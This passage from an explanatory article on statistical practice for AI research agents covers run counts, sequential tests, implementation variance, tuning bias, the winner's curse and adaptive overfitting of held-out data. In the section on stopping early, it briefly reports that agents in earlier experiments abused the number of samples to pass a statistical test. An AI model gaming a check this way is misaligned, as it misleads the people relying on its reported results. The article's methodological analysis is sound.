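Low power also makes accepted gains look larger than they are. With one run per program, the one-sided 5% threshold is 1.645 × √2 × σ, or 2.3σ, so a change with a true gain of σ passes only if noise raises its measured gain above 2.3σ. When such a change passes, its measured gain averages 3.1σ, about three times the true gain. With five runs per program, the average is 1.5 times the true gain, and with twenty it is 1.04 times.

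A small true gain can also show up as a loss. A gain of σ/4 does so in 43% of single-run comparisons. Significance testing doesn't remove the problem. With one run per program, a two-sided 5% test would flag a gain of this size only about 5% of the time, and 30% of the flagged results would have the wrong sign.

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent, which operates websites by clicking and typing, to correct specific mistakes. On the corrections that required clicking in the right place, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across training runs. They then considered a 7.7-point gain published by another group. If that experiment were as noisy as theirs, they calculated, a single run would reverse the gain 33 to 44% of the time, depending on whether they resampled their own measurements or assumed a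 normal distribution. A single run would still reverse a 20-point gain 25 to 34% of the time.

Sahu and Pandey did not repeat the published experiment, which may have been much less noisy, so they haven't shown that its result is wrong. But at their noise level, detecting a gain of 7.7 points would take nearly 240 runs per program by the formula above. They calculated that telling apart two of their own conditions, which differed by 18 points, would take about 46.

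Their earlier draft contains a false reject. It reported that training had failed to teach the agent one particular click, with 0 successes in 14, and concluded that training could not fix the problem. When they repeated the training with five seeds, the success rates on new test cases were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. These rates look more like two groups than a bell curve, as do the rates from ten runs. When rates fall into two groups, almost no run is close to the average, and the formula gives only a rough guide to sample size.

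The formula also gives the wrong number of runs if σ is wrong. Sahu and Pandey got a standard deviation of 0.36 when each run used freshly collected training data, but 0.18 when they drew every run's data from one batch. An agent that used the smaller number would plan a quarter of the runs it needed.

### Getting by with fewer runs

An agent that tests many changes against one baseline can measure the baseline thoroughly once and reuse the result. With m runs of the baseline and n of the changed program, the variance of the difference is σ²(1/n + 1/m). If m is large, detecting a gain of σ takes about 8 runs for each new idea instead of 16 for the idea and another 16 for the baseline. The saving lasts only until the agent accepts a change, because the new program then becomes the baseline and needs its own measurements.

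Pairing can save more. If both programs face the same conditions and their scores rise and fall together, much of the variation cancels when the agent subtracts one from the other. With a correlation of ρ between the paired scores, the variance of a single difference is

Var = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

so the number of runs shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.75, a comparison that took 16 runs per program takes 4.

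Test questions are the easiest thing to share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analyzes HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, and the researcher treats their scores as unrelated, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and so does averaging over many sampled answers instead. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because each removes a different part of the noise.

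Wang also compares two training runs that start from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software problems that Shen and colleagues used. When the runs were compared problem by problem, with one answer each, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the answers from five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 without extra training. This is strong evidence that one run produced a better model than the other, but weaker evidence that one training method is better, because a different seed might have changed which run scored higher.

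Sharing the training seed is less reliable. It barely helped with Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, where their results would put ρ below 0.3. But Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, suggests that it can work for small language models. The company ran 18 AI models as research agents on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings and is scored by the number of training steps needed. In 42 of roughly 100 agent runs, the agent found that repeating a program on the same seed changed the loss much less than switching seeds did. Several of the AI models then began comparing programs on shared seeds, which Prime Intellect says let them detect differences that an ordinary comparison would miss.

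Those repeats used an unchanged program, though, and a change to the code may undo the benefit. An agent can train both programs on the same five or so seeds and check whether their losses rise and fall together. If they don't, the runs still count as an ordinary comparison.

Another way to save runs is to stop early when the answer is clear. But an agent can't apply a 5% test after every run and stop at the first success, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. Testing at ten evenly spaced points with a two-sided 5% test raises the false accept rate to about 19%. Prime Intellect mentions that agents in its earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test, which may have been something like this repeated testing.

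A sequential test corrects for the repeated looks. The standard version, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, keeps a running total. After each pair of runs with observed gain d, the agent adds

(δ / 2σ²)(d − δ/2)

which is the logarithm of how much more probable that result would be if the true gain were δ than if it were zero. For a 5% false accept rate and 80% power, the agent accepts the change when the total passes ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and rejects it when the total falls below ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. Otherwise it runs another pair.

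With δ = σ, the sequential test takes roughly 7 pairs on average for a useless change and roughly 10 for a real one, while a fixed one-sided test takes 13. Stopping sooner on useless changes saves runs because most ideas are useless. The sequential test needs a value for σ in advance. An unlucky sequence can also go on for much longer than 13 pairs, so in practice an agent would set a maximum.

Agents and people more often use a cruder method, in which they run every idea once and repeat only the promising ones. Here is how that works out for the same 1,000 ideas, if the baseline's average is already known and the second stage uses eight new runs and a one-sided 5% threshold:

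| Plan | Total runs | Real improvements kept | Useless changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight runs for every idea | 8,000 | 44 | 48 |
| One run, then eight more if it beats the baseline | 5,100 | 37 | 24 |
| One run, then eight more if it beats the baseline by σ | 2,400 | 22 | 8 |

The strict screen rejects half of the real improvements after one run. It still finds the most per run, one for every 109 runs, compared with one for every 182 when every idea gets eight runs. The final judgment must use only the eight later runs, because the idea passed the screen partly through luck in the first.

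djdumpling and classmates screened in this way, and their single-run screen eliminated about a third of the ideas. The rest got eight runs each. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the stronger AI models ran borderline ideas on three seeds and paid for eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it, while the weaker ones often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one seed. The runs in which agents measured the noise themselves, and didn't rely on the slightly inflated figure in their instructions, were concentrated near the top of the ranking. This doesn't prove that measuring noise caused the better results, since a more capable model is likely to do both.

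### Rules that people have adopted

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* sets a wide margin for crediting a gain. The gain must average at least 2σ over ten new seeds, where σ comes from ten runs of the baseline.

That σ is the standard deviation of a single run, not the standard error of an average. With ten runs on each side, 2σ is about 4.5 standard errors, so a useless change would pass only a few times in a million. However, a true gain of σ would pass only about 1% of the time. This didn't matter for the main results, which were gains of 15σ on a rendezvous task and 5.2σ on a docking task, but the rule would be a poor choice for small refinements.

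Retraining on new seeds changed which program the system chose. On the docking task, where lower scores are better, the network with the best single run scored 0.33 in that run but averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the system selected it instead.

The baseline on this task had an average score of 8.45 and a standard deviation of 1.55. The difference between 0.61 and 0.38 is only 0.15 of that standard deviation and would count as noise, but it is nearly three standard errors when calculated from the two networks' own variation. A program's noise can shrink as the program improves, so an agent that keeps using the standard deviation from its first baseline will reject real gains later.

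The speedrun uses a significance test against a fixed target. In February 2025, Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) required a new record to come with enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that its average loss was at most 3.28. The contestant chooses the number of runs. Prime Intellect used a similar but stricter rule for its own experiment, with eight runs on seeds that the agent couldn't change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts if the true average were exactly 3.28. A baseline that the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 training steps needed 3,290 steps to pass this rule.

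A test against a target doesn't show that the new program is better than the old one. djdumpling's record added a small correction to the model's attention layers and cut training from 1,440 to 1,410 steps. These are the results of ten runs each on the students' own machine:

| Program | Steps | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,440 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Old, shortened | 1,410 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
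| New | 1,410 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

The post gives p ≈ 0.0014 for the new program's improvement over the old one, but that value matches a test of the new program against a loss of 3.28. The old program at 1,440 steps and the new program differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the new one has a lower loss.

The best test of the correction compares the two programs trained for 1,410 steps. Their results differ by 0.0045, or about ten standard errors, so the correction almost certainly helps in this setting. A handful of runs would have been enough to detect the effect, because it is more than three times the standard deviation of a single run. An agent that compared the new program only with the full-length run of the old one might have concluded that the correction did nothing.

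Neither test sets a minimum size for a gain, so a trivial improvement can pass with enough runs. The *record submissions* page for Parameter Golf, a model-training contest run by OpenAI, requires a gain of at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) over the current leader, with evidence at p < 0.01. Changes that only make the code faster are exempt from the statistical requirement.

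### When one run per idea is enough

All of these methods use runs on ideas the agent has already tried, which leaves fewer runs for new ideas. If runs take a lot of time or compute and new ideas are easy to generate, testing many ideas once each can work better, even though the agent will misjudge many of them.

Some effects are also so large that one run is enough to detect them. When djdumpling halved the width of one part of the network, the loss rose by 0.04, nearly thirty times the standard deviation. Another change made training break down at every setting the students tried.

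For less obvious cases, suppose the agent has 64 runs and wants to end up with the best single idea it can find. It tests k ideas n times each, with k × n = 64, and picks the one with the best average. Let the true effects of ideas follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The average true effect of the chosen idea, relative to the average idea, is then

e(k) × τ × √(τ² / (τ² + σ²/n))

Here e(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal values. It grows slowly, from 1.4 for 8 ideas to 2.3 for 64. The square root measures how well the scores track the true effects, and it approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. The table gives the result in units of τ.

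| Runs per idea | Ideas tested | τ = 2σ | τ = σ | τ = σ/2 | τ = σ/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | **2.10** | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.95 | **1.69** | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.71 | 1.58 | **1.25** | 0.79 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.16 | **0.82** |
| 16 | 4 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

One run per idea is best when ideas differ by clearly more than the noise. When the differences are about as large as the noise, one run and two runs per idea are nearly tied. When ideas differ by only a quarter of σ, testing 8 ideas eight times each is best, and testing 64 ideas once each loses about 30% of the possible gain. These comparisons stay the same if the average idea does harm, because that lowers every entry by the same amount.

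The best number of runs probably rises as a project progresses. Early on, a crude baseline leaves room for large improvements, and a single run is enough to detect them. After the record has been broken dozens of times, most of the remaining gains are about the size of the noise or smaller.

The calculation also assumes that trying another idea takes no work beyond its runs. If the agent spends hours writing and debugging each idea, repeating a test takes less time than trying a new one. The calculation also assumes that the goal is only to find a good program, not to learn how well each idea works. An agent that tests 64 ideas once each learns very little about any particular one, including the winner, although it can retest the winner at the end with a few more runs.

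Finally, useless changes have to be nearly harmless to keep, and in a long search they may not be. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two agents that had made about 10,000 runs on the optimizer version of the contest. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When one agent tested its best program without each component in turn and readjusted some settings, it saved about 20 more training steps, because some of the components had been making the program worse.

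## Does a result test the idea or one implementation of it?

Running a program on more seeds measures that program more precisely, but the idea behind it is harder to measure. An idea is usually a few sentences, which leave many decisions to whoever writes the code. The score depends on those decisions, the settings and any bugs, as well as on the idea.

*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The idea was to add the products of pairs of input features to a classifier's inputs, and a language model wrote three separate programs for it. The baseline classified 216 of 231 test examples correctly.

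| Program | How it built the products | Learning rate | Correct | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaled the features, included squares, scaled again | 0.08 | 221 | +2.16 points |
| 2 | Scaled the features, left out squares, added the original features twice | 0.08 | 217 | +0.43 points |
| 3 | Left out squares, scaled only at the end | 0.05 | 212 | −1.73 points |

An agent that happened to write program 1 would keep the idea, while one that wrote program 3 would discard it. The gap between the two programs is probably not due to chance in the choice of test examples. Of the examples that only one of the two got right, program 1 got ten and program 3 got one. If the programs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The researchers picked this case after seeing the results, so it shows that such reversals can happen but can't be used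 to estimate how often they do.

### Writing the same idea many times

To find out how much the choice of program matters in general, Ning and colleagues collected 3,048 attempts on 31 classification tasks whose data were tables of numbers. Each idea had a fixed description of what a program must do and what its writer could choose. A language model implemented each description several times in separate sessions. The baseline was gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees.

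The main round covered 18 tasks with four ideas each: stopping training early, filtering out features, removing correlations between features ("whitening"), and replacing the trees with a support vector machine. The model worked in a bounded mode, where it could make only four calls per program, and an agentic mode, where it read and edited files over a longer session.

For each task and mode, the researchers picked the idea whose five programs had the highest average score on development data, and kept that idea's best program. They then compared this program with twelve new programs for the same idea, using a separate test split and three seeds per program. A program that failed to run counted as losing a tenth of the baseline's accuracy.

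| | Bounded mode | Agentic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the selected program over the baseline | 0.48 points | 0.80 points |
| Average gain of new programs for the same idea | 0.10 points | 0.35 points |
| Difference (95% interval) | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |
| Median difference across tasks | 0.03 points | 0.02 points |
| Share of the total difference from one task | 51% | 71% |

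On average, more than half of the selected program's gain disappeared when the model implemented the idea again. The fraction is very uncertain because the selected programs' own gains, 0.48 and 0.80 points, have 95% intervals that include zero. The scores that got these programs selected were another 0.24 and 0.68 points higher, though those differences are also uncertain.

The effect was also uneven across tasks, and on a typical task it was close to zero. In the agentic mode, most of it came from a dataset with only 108 test examples, where the 5.7-point difference amounts to about six examples. The average stayed positive whichever single task the researchers left out. But when they counted only programs that ran and that a language model judged faithful to the description, leaving out that dataset cut the agentic difference from 0.33 points to 0.01.

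The researchers specified this comparison in advance, but as a secondary one. In their four primary tests, they checked whether the way of combining scores affects which idea gets picked, and they found no clear effect (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.56). In particular, averaging five programs per idea did not clearly lead to better choices than writing one. The estimated benefit was zero in the bounded mode, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.34 points, and 0.14 points in the agentic mode, with an interval that just included zero.

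This is probably because the four ideas were very different. Among faithful programs, differences between ideas accounted for about 90% of the variance in scores within a task, so one program was often enough to find the best idea. But one program gave a poor estimate of how much the idea would gain, and an agent would find it harder to choose between two similar ideas.

Picking the best of four ideas also doesn't guarantee a useful one. The selected idea was worse than the baseline on a third of the tasks in the bounded mode and 22% in the agentic mode. Adding the baseline as a fifth option halved both rates, but the rule then passed over a useful idea on 28% of the tasks in the bounded mode and 17% in the agentic mode.

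These results all come from tabular problems with at most 20,000 rows and from language models made by one company, DeepSeek. The main round tested only four kinds of idea. Nobody has run the same audit on language model training, where the code's share of the variation could be much larger or smaller.

### More programs or more seeds?

Suppose an agent writes J programs for an idea and runs each on K seeds. Ning and colleagues model each score as the sum of three parts:

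score = average for the idea + program effect + seed effect

If the program effect has standard deviation σ_M and the seed effect σ_R, the variance of the overall average is

v = σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK)

Running more seeds reduces the error from variation between runs (σ_R), but not the error from variation between implementations of the same idea (σ_M). In the bounded mode, σ_M was about 1.17 accuracy points and σ_R about 0.46. An agent that ran one program on twelve seeds would calculate a standard error of 0.13 points, which is correct for that program. As an estimate of the idea, the same average has a standard error of about 1.18 points, roughly nine times as large.

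The support vector machines are an extreme case. Each of the 214 faithful SVM programs in the bounded mode got the same score on all three seeds, so an agent that measured noise by changing the seed would have found none. But the scores of different programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about 0.76 points.

How to divide a budget depends on what each part costs. If writing a program costs c_M and running one seed costs c_R, the total is B = J(c_M + K·c_R). Substituting this into the variance gives

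v = (σ_M² + σ_R²/K)(c_M + K·c_R)/B

which is smallest at

K* = (σ_R/σ_M) √(c_M/c_R)

In the bounded mode, writing and reviewing a program took 35.25 seconds and running a seed took 13.79 seconds, so the optimal number of seeds per program is K* = 0.39 × 1.60 = 0.63. An agent can't run less than one seed, so it should run one per program and use the remaining time for more programs. The researchers used twelve programs with three seeds each, which takes about 920 seconds and gives a variance of 0.120. Eighteen programs with one seed each would fit in the same time and reduce the variance to 0.088.

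A second seed per program is worthwhile only when writing a program takes at least about 13 times the resources of running a seed. For a research agent that trains language models, running the code usually takes more resources than writing it, which favors one seed per program even more strongly. More seeds can be better with human programmers. If a person needed 100 hours to write each program and a seed took five minutes to run, the same variances would favor about 14 seeds per program.

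The best split between writing new programs and rerunning existing ones with new seeds also depends on the idea. For early stopping, results did not vary measurably between programs, so an extra run would help equally with old or new code. For whitening, nearly all the variation came from the code, so running the same program with a second seed would have been almost useless.

In this model, the risk of choosing the wrong idea also depends strongly on the gap between the ideas. If one idea is truly better than another by Δ, the agent picks the wrong one with probability Φ(−Δ/s), where s² is the sum of the two variances. With the bounded-mode figures and a gap of 1 point, the agent picks the wrong idea 29% of the time when it tests one program per idea and 10% of the time when it tests five. With a gap of 4 points, the error rate is only about 1% with one program per idea.

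### Reusing the code or trusting the idea

An agent that gets a good result can build on the program that produced it, or it can conclude that the idea works and apply it elsewhere.

To decide whether to keep the program, the agent needs evidence only about that program. It should test the program on data that played no part in the selection and, if it will train the program again, with new seeds. The reason the program is better doesn't matter much, so even a lucky coding choice unrelated to the idea is worth keeping if the gain is real.

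The effects of such choices often carry over to new data. Among programs for the same idea, Ning and colleagues found that scores on the development split correlated with scores on the test split, at 0.59 in the bounded mode and 0.68 in the agentic mode. With Jordan's image classifiers, by contrast, runs that did well on half of the test images did no better than average on the other half. A lucky implementation may therefore be worth keeping, even though a lucky seed usually gives no benefit on new data.

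Trusting the idea requires new implementations, written from its description by someone who hasn't seen the winning code. Anyone who has seen it will probably copy the choices that made it win. The average result has to include failed attempts, because the next person to try the idea may also fail. That average depends on who writes the code, so an idea can be more useful to a skilled programmer than to a weak one.

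The simplest research loop keeps only code, so evidence about the program is enough while the loop runs. Evidence about the idea becomes necessary when someone reads the log and moves a change into a different codebase or publishes it as a finding. If a particular detail turns out to be responsible for the gain, such as including the squares in the first example, the description of the idea should include that detail, and the more specific idea then needs its own test.

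### Good ideas that fail because of the code

Agents can mistake a fault in the code for a flaw in the idea. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, describes an agent whose program ran out of memory and who concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The program was building a large matrix that it didn't need. Once the agent replaced that step, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which covers four attempts at autonomous research, reports that minor coding errors led agents to revise the whole idea.

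How often an idea is lost to failed code depends heavily on the model that writes the code. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose ideas for improving a small model's mathematics and then code them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result 84% of the time when it coded them itself, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 coded them. A current agent should lose fewer ideas to failed code, because these are 2025 models and the system did not try to fix programs that crashed during training.

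Implementation errors most affect ideas that need a lot of new code. In a second task, training a small language model, the baseline's loss was 3.255. GPT-5's ideas for changing settings averaged 3.254, while its ideas for new algorithms averaged 3.894, even though the best result came from a new algorithm. An average that high suggests that many of the programs were broken, rather than that the ideas were slightly harmful. An agent that learned from these averages would learn to prefer changing settings.

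The clearest evidence of false rejects comes from ideas already known to work. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce each of 19 successive records from the nanoGPT speedrun, starting from the previous record's code. With pseudocode and two written explanations of the change, the best agent recovered about 46% of the speedup on average. With only a short text description, the same model recovered between 16% and 26%, depending on how it searched. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, generally did worse with a single description than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. These models date from early 2025, so the figures are out of date, but they show that an agent's poor programming can make good ideas look useless.

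A crash is easy to notice, but a program with a subtler error still produces a score. The taxonomy in *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can rediscover published findings, also includes these subtler errors, such as forgetting to normalize the data, extracting the wrong part of a model's answer, or leaving out an important control.

In Ning and colleagues' study, one support vector machine scored 17.11% on a five-class task, while two other programs for the same idea scored 55.87%. The low-scoring program stopped at its limit of 300 iterations, before it had converged. Its other settings also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. The baseline scored 68.42%, so the agent would have been right to reject the idea, but it would have greatly overestimated how far the idea fell short. The original log contained no warning, though a later rerun produced one. Code review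 can miss errors too. Another program passed two reviews by a language model, then crashed because its scoring function took the wrong arguments.

### What happens when experts write the code

Bad code should be a smaller problem if careful people implement each idea. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each spend about 100 hours implementing one randomly assigned idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers had scored them as proposals, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

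| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They were higher than the other group's at the start and lower at the end, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not significant.

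Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the idea about equally for both groups. The researchers made about three changes per idea, nearly all to details such as datasets and sample sizes. In six of the AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusion. A more likely explanation is that reviewers tend to assume a proposed method will work. Once they had results, they saw that some methods barely beat a simple prompt, and they noticed missing baselines and high computing requirements.

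For most measures, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated, so an expert's opinion of a proposal is a poor substitute for running it, at least for ideas of this kind.

However, each idea had only one implementation. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, because good and bad implementers should average out, but it can't separate the idea's effect from the implementer's in any single project. Another project never reached the reviewers because its idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method, which left hardly any idea to test.

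### New methods that win through better tuning

Even with correct code, a comparison can favor the new method because its settings suit it better. Suppose two methods can reach the same lowest loss, and that each one's loss rises as the learning rate h moves away from its own best value h*:

L(h) = L_min + a(log₁₀ h − log₁₀ h*)²

If the two methods' best learning rates differ by a factor of ten, the new method looks better by an amount *a* when both are run at its best rate, and worse by *a* when both are run at the baseline's. The two methods perform equally at the rate halfway between on a logarithmic scale. Running more seeds at any one of these rates would make that result look more certain, but wouldn't correct for the choice of rate.

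LoRA is a popular way to fine-tune a language model by training a small set of added weights. Researchers have published many variants that they claim beat it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The best scores of all ten methods were within 1 to 2% of each other. On one mathematics test, the gap between best and worst was 0.84 points, although the best learning rates for plain LoRA and a variant called PiSSA differed by a factor of ten.

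*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how much a comparison at a single learning rate can mislead. At the lowest of eight learning rates, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. But when each method was judged by its best score across all eight rates, plain LoRA beat most variants. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it can learn at a rate that is much too low for plain LoRA.

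The problem predates LoRA. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier reassessment of the LSTM, once the standard network for language, in which two published improvements turned out to come from more careful tuning. Ranganath (2026) points out in *Navigating LLM Valley* that claims about new optimizers are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

Unequal tuning can bias a research agent's comparison against a new idea or in its favor. If the agent has tuned the baseline over dozens of accepted changes and tries each new idea once with the same settings, it will reject ideas that needed a different learning rate. If it tries a new idea with ten learning rates and compares the best result with a baseline it never retuned, it will credit the idea with gains that come from tuning.

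Si and colleagues' automated system made its largest gain on the mathematics task, from 48.0% to 69.4% accuracy, by replacing the standard training algorithm, GRPO, with a simpler one and then tuning the settings precisely. The new program is clearly better than the code the agent started with. But the system kept the simpler algorithm in all later rounds of the search, so GRPO did not get the same tuning, and we can't tell how much of the 21-point gain came from changing the algorithm.

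*The Agentic Researcher* recommends changing one thing per experiment, because agents tend to add a new idea to a successful one before testing either properly. But when an experiment compares a new method with an existing one, keeping every other setting fixed isn't enough, since those settings may suit only one of the methods. A fairer test gives both methods the same number of tuning runs over ranges wide enough to include each one's best setting. If the best result lies at the edge of the range, the agent should extend the range before comparing the methods.

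## How far does keeping the best of many experiments overstate progress?

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect on average loss. It knows the baseline's average loss well from many runs, and it runs each changed program once. The changed programs' losses then differ from that average only by chance, with standard deviation σ. About 50 of the changes will look better than the baseline, and the best will look better by about 2.5σ.

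If 100 changes have no real effect and the noise in each run is independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the noise in one run stays below xσ with probability Φ(x), and the noise in all 100 stays below xσ with probability Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. The largest of the 100 noise values averages 2.51σ. With σ = 0.008, as in Kim and colleagues' small language models, the best-looking change would appear to lower the loss by 0.020 on average. The expected maximum grows slowly, from 1.5σ for 10 changes to 3.2σ for 1,000 and 3.9σ for 10,000, so most of this false progress comes from the first few dozen experiments.

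Real searches also contain changes that work. Let the true gains follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The measured gains then have variance τ² + σ², and the best of k lies above their average by

e(k) √(τ² + σ²)

where e(k) is again the expected maximum of k standard normal values. Only a fraction of this advantage is real. True differences account for a share h = τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the variance, and the best estimate of a change's true advantage is h times its measured advantage. What remains is the winner's curse:

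overstatement = (1 − h) e(k) √(τ² + σ²)

For 100 changes this gives:

| Spread of true gains | Measured advantage of the best | True advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51σ | 0 | 2.51σ |
| τ = σ/2 | 2.80σ | 0.56σ | 2.24σ |
| τ = σ | 3.55σ | 1.77σ | 1.77σ |
| τ = 2σ | 5.61σ | 4.49σ | 1.12σ |

Picking the top scorer is still the best available choice in every row, but reporting its winning score as its quality is a mistake. Rerunning the winner on new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its average loss on the same data, and the agent should expect a smaller gain than the winning score showed.

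### Correcting for many tests

If all 100 changes are worthless and the agent tests each at a 5% threshold, the probability that at least one passes, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each change must then pass at 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which requires a measured gain of 3.3σ instead of 1.6σ. This holds the family-wise error rate to 5% but greatly reduces power, so a true gain of 2σ would pass 10% of the time instead of 64%.

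An agent that accepts many changes can usually tolerate a few useless ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted changes that are useless, and Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control it in 1995. With 100 changes and a target rate of 5%, the agent sorts the changes by p-value (the probability that a useless change would score at least as well). It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/100, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/100, and so on. It then finds the last change whose p-value is within its limit and accepts that change and all those before it.

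| Rank | Measured gain | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7σ | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 3.4σ | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 3.1σ | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 2.9σ | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 2.6σ | 0.0047 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 2.3σ | 0.0107 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |

If the other 94 changes also miss their limits, Bonferroni accepts two changes and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four.

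Both methods need the complete list of tests. A research loop has no such list, because the agent decides what to try next after seeing the last result, and nobody knows in advance how long the loop will run. Neither method addresses the other problem, that every test uses the same data.

### When each proposal depends on earlier scores

Because every experiment is scored on the same selection set, an agent that uses earlier scores to design its next experiment can fit that set's examples much faster than an agent that works through a fixed list of experiments.

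On 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can predict, every model's true accuracy is 50%. If an agent scores 100 random guessers on them, the best one gets about 54%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. The agent can get a higher score by reversing the answers of every guesser that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of all 100. The vote gets about 60% of these questions right and 50% of any new ones. With 1,000 guessers, the best single one scores 55% and the vote 79%. The vote scores higher because each guesser's score gives a little information about the right answers, and the vote combines that information.

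In 2015, two groups proposed ways to limit how much an agent can learn about the held-out data from its scores. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score; otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The agent therefore learns about the held-out data mainly when it has overfitted, so it can test many more models on the same data before the scores become unreliable. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, designed for competition leaderboards, releases a new rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far.

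Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the Ladder's answer to a single bit, which is whether the new model beat the best so far. This makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned. Suppose it submits up to 50 models, and the seventh improvement has just occurred. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. For a given set of training data and seeds, at most 14 million different models could hold the record at that point. If N is this count, n is the number of selection examples and δ is the allowed probability of failure, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most

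√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

With 5,000 examples and a 5% failure probability shared among the seven improvements, the limit on the error is 2.4 points for the first record holder and 4.7 for the seventh. The limit only doubles with 14 million possibilities because N is inside a logarithm. For accuracies far from 50%, a sharper version of the formula cuts the limit by up to half. But agents often look for gains well below one point, and the simple formula would need about 440,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most half a point.

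### Why public test sets held up

The bound covers the worst case, and reusing test sets has done much less harm in practice. In 2019, after researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for years, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new sets, but Bertran and colleagues recount that most improvements on the old sets carried over. If the classifiers had heavily overfit the old sets, the methods tuned hardest to those sets would have lost their advantage on the new ones.

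A second study from 2019, by Roelofs and colleagues, covered more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where participants see a public leaderboard while they work and are ranked at the end on separate data. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One proposed explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. Bertran and colleagues tested this with research agents based on Claude Opus, on eight tasks that ranged from census data to language modeling. The agents ran up to several hundred experiments per task, with full access to their selection-set scores. Selection and held-out scores stayed close throughout on all eight tasks. Agents that received only the Ladder's one-bit answers did as well or slightly better, which suggests that most useful changes were large enough to detect without precise scores.

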